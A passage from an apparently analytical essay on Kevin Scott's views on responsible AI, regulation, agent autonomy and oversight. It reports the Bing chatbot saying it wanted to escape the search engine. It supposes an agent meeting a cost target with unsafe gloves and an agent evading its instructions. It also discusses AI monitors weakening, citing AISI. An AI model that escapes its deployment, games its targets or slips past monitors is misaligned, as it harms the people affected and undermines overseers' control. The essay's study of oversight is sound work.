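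Scott told VEDP that the direst predictions of job losses had already proved too pessimistic. But forecasts go out of date quickly, whether optimistic or pessimistic. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* (2025) cites as an example a 2019 Brookings study that used data from 1980 to 2016 to estimate AI's effect on 800 occupations up to 2030, and warned that routine tasks were the most exposed. AI has since gone furthest in programming, which few people in 2019 would have called routine. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that AI will change the value of people's expertise as well as eliminate jobs, and that it is very hard to predict which occupations will do well.

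That complicates the book's argument, because it describes two ways rural people can gain. They can use AI in a business they already know, like the Bass brothers, or train for a technology job near home, like the students in Jefferson. Language models have made the first much easier but have probably made the second riskier, at least for beginners, since a farmer who can ask an agent for a program has less need to hire a young programmer.

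## What does Scott mean by developing AI responsibly?

Scott mostly means that a company should look for harm before it releases an AI product and limit the damage when something goes wrong. He has talked about this in interviews since 2019. He also complains, though less often, that the public hears too little about AI's benefits. He has said least about people losing control of AI. No confirmed LinkedIn post or article by him discusses any of these subjects.

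Scott gave his clearest definition in 2024, in *Empowering people with AI*, an interview on the Positive Leadership podcast with his former Microsoft colleague Jean-Philippe Courtois. He compared responsible AI to accounting. A company publishes its standard, sets up controls so that employees follow it, and keeps its processes open to some degree of audit. He said every company that develops or deploys AI needs such a framework, just as it has a board audit committee and outside auditors.

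Microsoft has built the internal part of this oversight. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith, lead its Responsible AI Council, and every AI project should go through an impact assessment. But unlike an outside auditor, Scott works for the company whose projects he helps to judge. He also led its bet on AI, so he has strong reasons to want those projects.

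Smith said on his podcast, Tools and Weapons, that Scott formed his guiding philosophy for creating technology at LinkedIn. Drawing on LinkedIn's example, Scott told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2019 that a social network with a clear purpose, such as helping people find work, is easier to police than a general one, because software can more easily detect what doesn't belong.

### Errors and misuse

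Scott thinks AI, like other software, can't be built without bugs. In Tech Brew's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott thinks AI should be regulated* (2022), he said companies will always release things that behave in ways they didn't anticipate. He said they should prevent the harms they can foresee and respond quickly to "limit the blast radius" of the rest.

His best example is a language model from Microsoft's Turing family that the company decided not to publish. Microsoft had planned to let anyone download the model's weights (its parameters). Scott pushed hard for this because outside researchers might find harms and uses that the company had missed. An internal review then found many possible harms that Microsoft didn't know how to control, including bias and disinformation, so it gave access to selected research institutions instead.

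The review stopped something the chief technology officer wanted, which is good evidence that it had some power. It was also the right sort of release to stop, because Microsoft can't take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it can change a product that runs on its own servers.

Scott worried about careless developers as well as malicious ones. A developer might wrongly assume that a model is safe for some purpose and carry its biases into a new product. For example, Scott told Fridman that a model can learn from its training data that all doctors are men.

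Scott was also worried about fake video in 2019. Convincing fakes had been expensive to make, and he didn't think people were ready for them to become cheap. He suggested attaching a cryptographic signature to genuine videos, so that a viewer could click to confirm that a video came from the White House, for example. This would protect the White House better than it would protect a private person, because most people don't sign their videos, so a missing signature wouldn't show that a video was fake.

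Microsoft chose for a time not to deploy its voice-imitation technology because of the risk of fraud. Scott told Courtois that his team did use it for people with ALS, a disease that can take away speech. The team records them while they can still talk so that a computer can later speak in their voice.

### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, the chatbot wrote to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). According to Gizmodo, it also occasionally produced antisemitic remarks for other users. Microsoft responded by limiting Bing's answers.

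Scott took this calmly. His friend Mike Volpi, a venture capitalist, told Albergotti that Scott's reaction was "ok, bad. We can fix it in a week." By May Scott was telling the technology site The Verge that Sydney might come back someday.

He explained the usual safeguards that month in No Priors' *Going Full Send on AI* (2023), a podcast interview. A copilot adds standing instructions, called a meta-prompt, to whatever the user types. One filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and another checks the model's answer. The system may repeat this process several times before the user sees anything. Albergotti reported that Scott was by then thinking less about making models bigger and more about safeguards like these, including ways to stop hackers from putting malware into plugins.

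Filters keep bad answers from reaching users but don't remove whatever in the model produces them. That is often good enough for a chatbot, because a columnist who gets a declaration of love from one can close the window. A fix a week later helps much less if an agent has already wired money to a stranger.

Scott told No Priors that his biggest question about the open-source community was how it would deal with safety. Safety filters are part of the product around a model, so someone who downloads only the model can run it without them.

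### What the public hears about AI

Scott usually puts AI's benefits first when he addresses the public. In *I'm Kevin Scott, Chief Technology Officer of Microsoft*, his introduction to a 2022 question session on Reddit, he said AI is "an incredibly useful tool" when people build and use it responsibly.

Scott told No Priors that newspapers were right to cover responsible AI and regulation, but should also run a few articles on Sal Khan's TED talk about AI tutors. Khan's case rests on a study by Benjamin Bloom, in which the average student with a tutor did better than 98% of students in an ordinary class. Scott thinks every student deserves that kind of teaching for free, and that only something like AI could realistically provide it. Bloom's students had human tutors, though, so his result doesn't show that an AI tutor would do as well.

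Scott added that there was no precedent for getting such benefits "by starting from pessimism first". He had similarly told Fridman in 2019 that people who grow too pessimistic about technology may fail to prepare for the best future it could bring.

Scott has a point about neglected benefits, but he overstates the case against pessimism. Aircraft are safe partly because engineers assume that parts will fail. Scott himself told Sequoia Capital that he is a pessimist in the short term.

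However, Scott doesn't think companies are free to ignore a pessimistic public. When Courtois asked him whether people get to vote on AI, he replied that they "totally" do. He said technology companies operate with society's permission and can lose it, and that people vote every day by telling companies what they like and dislike. Such feedback works best for customers, but someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned may never have been a customer of the company that made the tool, so they need legal protection.

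### Regulation and the extinction statement

Scott has repeatedly supported regulation. In 2019 he wanted governments to decide democratically where the police and others may use face recognition. He thought San Francisco's ban on its use by city agencies might prove too broad, but he preferred too much caution to too little until proper rules existed. "You absolutely need regulation," he told Albergotti in 2023. He added that some already applied, and that a healthcare copilot, for example, would have to comply with privacy law.

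Scott told Tech Brew that laws should focus on "the what versus the how". For example, a law could forbid a hiring tool from rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men, without prescribing how to test for it. This is good advice because a prescribed test might be out of date within a year or two, though following it requires someone who can measure the result.

In 2024 Scott warned Courtois that governments that act too early might regulate the wrong thing or hold back something valuable. He wants people to try the technology first so that their experience can inform the rules. That approach is reasonable for copilots, but it can't work for a disaster that nobody survives to learn from, and Scott has signed a warning about that kind of disaster.

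The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The published signatories include "Kevin Scott, CTO, Microsoft", Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported Scott's signature on 30 May, a week after his appearance at Build.

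Scott's signature shows that he took the risk of extinction seriously enough to sign with his name and job title, but not what he thought might cause extinction. Some signatories may fear AI systems that people can't control, and others may fear people using AI to make weapons.

It also fits awkwardly with what he had told No Priors earlier that month. After one of the hosts praised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for their care over safety, Scott said that, as a citizen, he wasn't worried about his competitors doing something unsafe. He did ask for safeguards around the largest models in the same conversation, though he thought most rules should deal with deployments. Perhaps he trusted the companies' intentions but feared what might happen despite them. But anyone who ranks AI with nuclear war has good reason to want outside checks on careful companies too.

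### Autonomy and trust

Scott came closer to discussing control in his San Francisco talk of June 2026, although he didn't mention extinction. His fifth and last distinction was between autonomy and trust. He said that even if developers solved all the other problems and built systems that could do complicated jobs from start to finish, people would still need to trust that the systems were doing the work correctly and in line with their interests and values. Developers would therefore have to think about more than a beautiful interface and a product that passes its tests, he said.

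Suppose a hospital tells an agent to spend less on supplies. The agent could meet its target by ordering cheaper gloves that tear. The order would pass every automatic check on price and delivery date, but the nurses would be worse off.

Microsoft quotes Scott as calling autonomy a "pipe dream" because "You're always going to have human oversight". In the transcript of his remarks on stage, *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality*, he applies the phrase more narrowly, to the "tons and tons of things" that regulation will always require people to oversee. He leaves open the possibility of full autonomy elsewhere, but predicts that no one will give software that autonomy until it is really trustworthy.

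Microsoft's write-up names five safeguards that deployment still requires: governance, identity, access control, transparency and human oversight. It doesn't explain them, but a company that lets an agent pay its bills could use all five. Governance could mean making one manager responsible for the agent's mistakes and for deciding which bills it handles. Identity would give the agent its own login, so that records show which payments it made. Access control could limit it to regular suppliers and payments under $500. Transparency would let staff see what it did and why, and human oversight would let one of them stop it.

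Some of these safeguards protect the company even if nobody understands the model. The $500 limit holds if the bank enforces it, whether the agent has made a mistake or is trying to get around its instructions. Oversight is less reliable because someone has to notice that something is wrong.

### Will human oversight work?

People may be unable to provide the oversight that AI needs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models before their release, agrees with Scott that oversight is needed. AISI argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the quality of oversight will determine how much people can trust AI systems as they take on longer and more autonomous tasks. It uses "oversight" to mean auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

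Monitoring agents is already more than one person can do by hand. An employee in charge of 20 agents, each taking 300 steps a day, would need nearly 17 hours to check a day's work at ten seconds a step. Scott said in February that the most ambitious teams at Microsoft were running out of attention for their agents.

Companies therefore use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, and often its written reasoning about what to do next, and tries to stop it before it causes harm. The human overseer may see only what the monitor flags, so if the monitor misses something, the person probably will too.

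AISI's pre-deployment tests suggest that monitoring AI systems is getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, the institute reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. These test trends don't show that oversight has failed in ordinary companies. But AISI's findings deserve attention because the institute has no AI products to sell and sees new models before the public does.

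The institute's account is also evidence against Scott's prediction that people will wait for trustworthy software before handing over their work. Companies are already giving agents longer tasks and more autonomy, though developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. Recent incidents, one of them in AISI's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. An agent saves time from the first day, but its owner may not discover for months that it can't be trusted. Requiring human approval won't necessarily help, because a tired employee can approve the hundredth request of the day without reading it.

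If monitoring keeps getting weaker, careful companies will have to rely more on hard limits like the $500 cap, and their agents will be less autonomous than the salespeople promised. Full autonomy would then be unrealistic for much more work than Scott had in mind. Less careful companies will let agents do things that nobody can check, and may well look more productive until something goes wrong.
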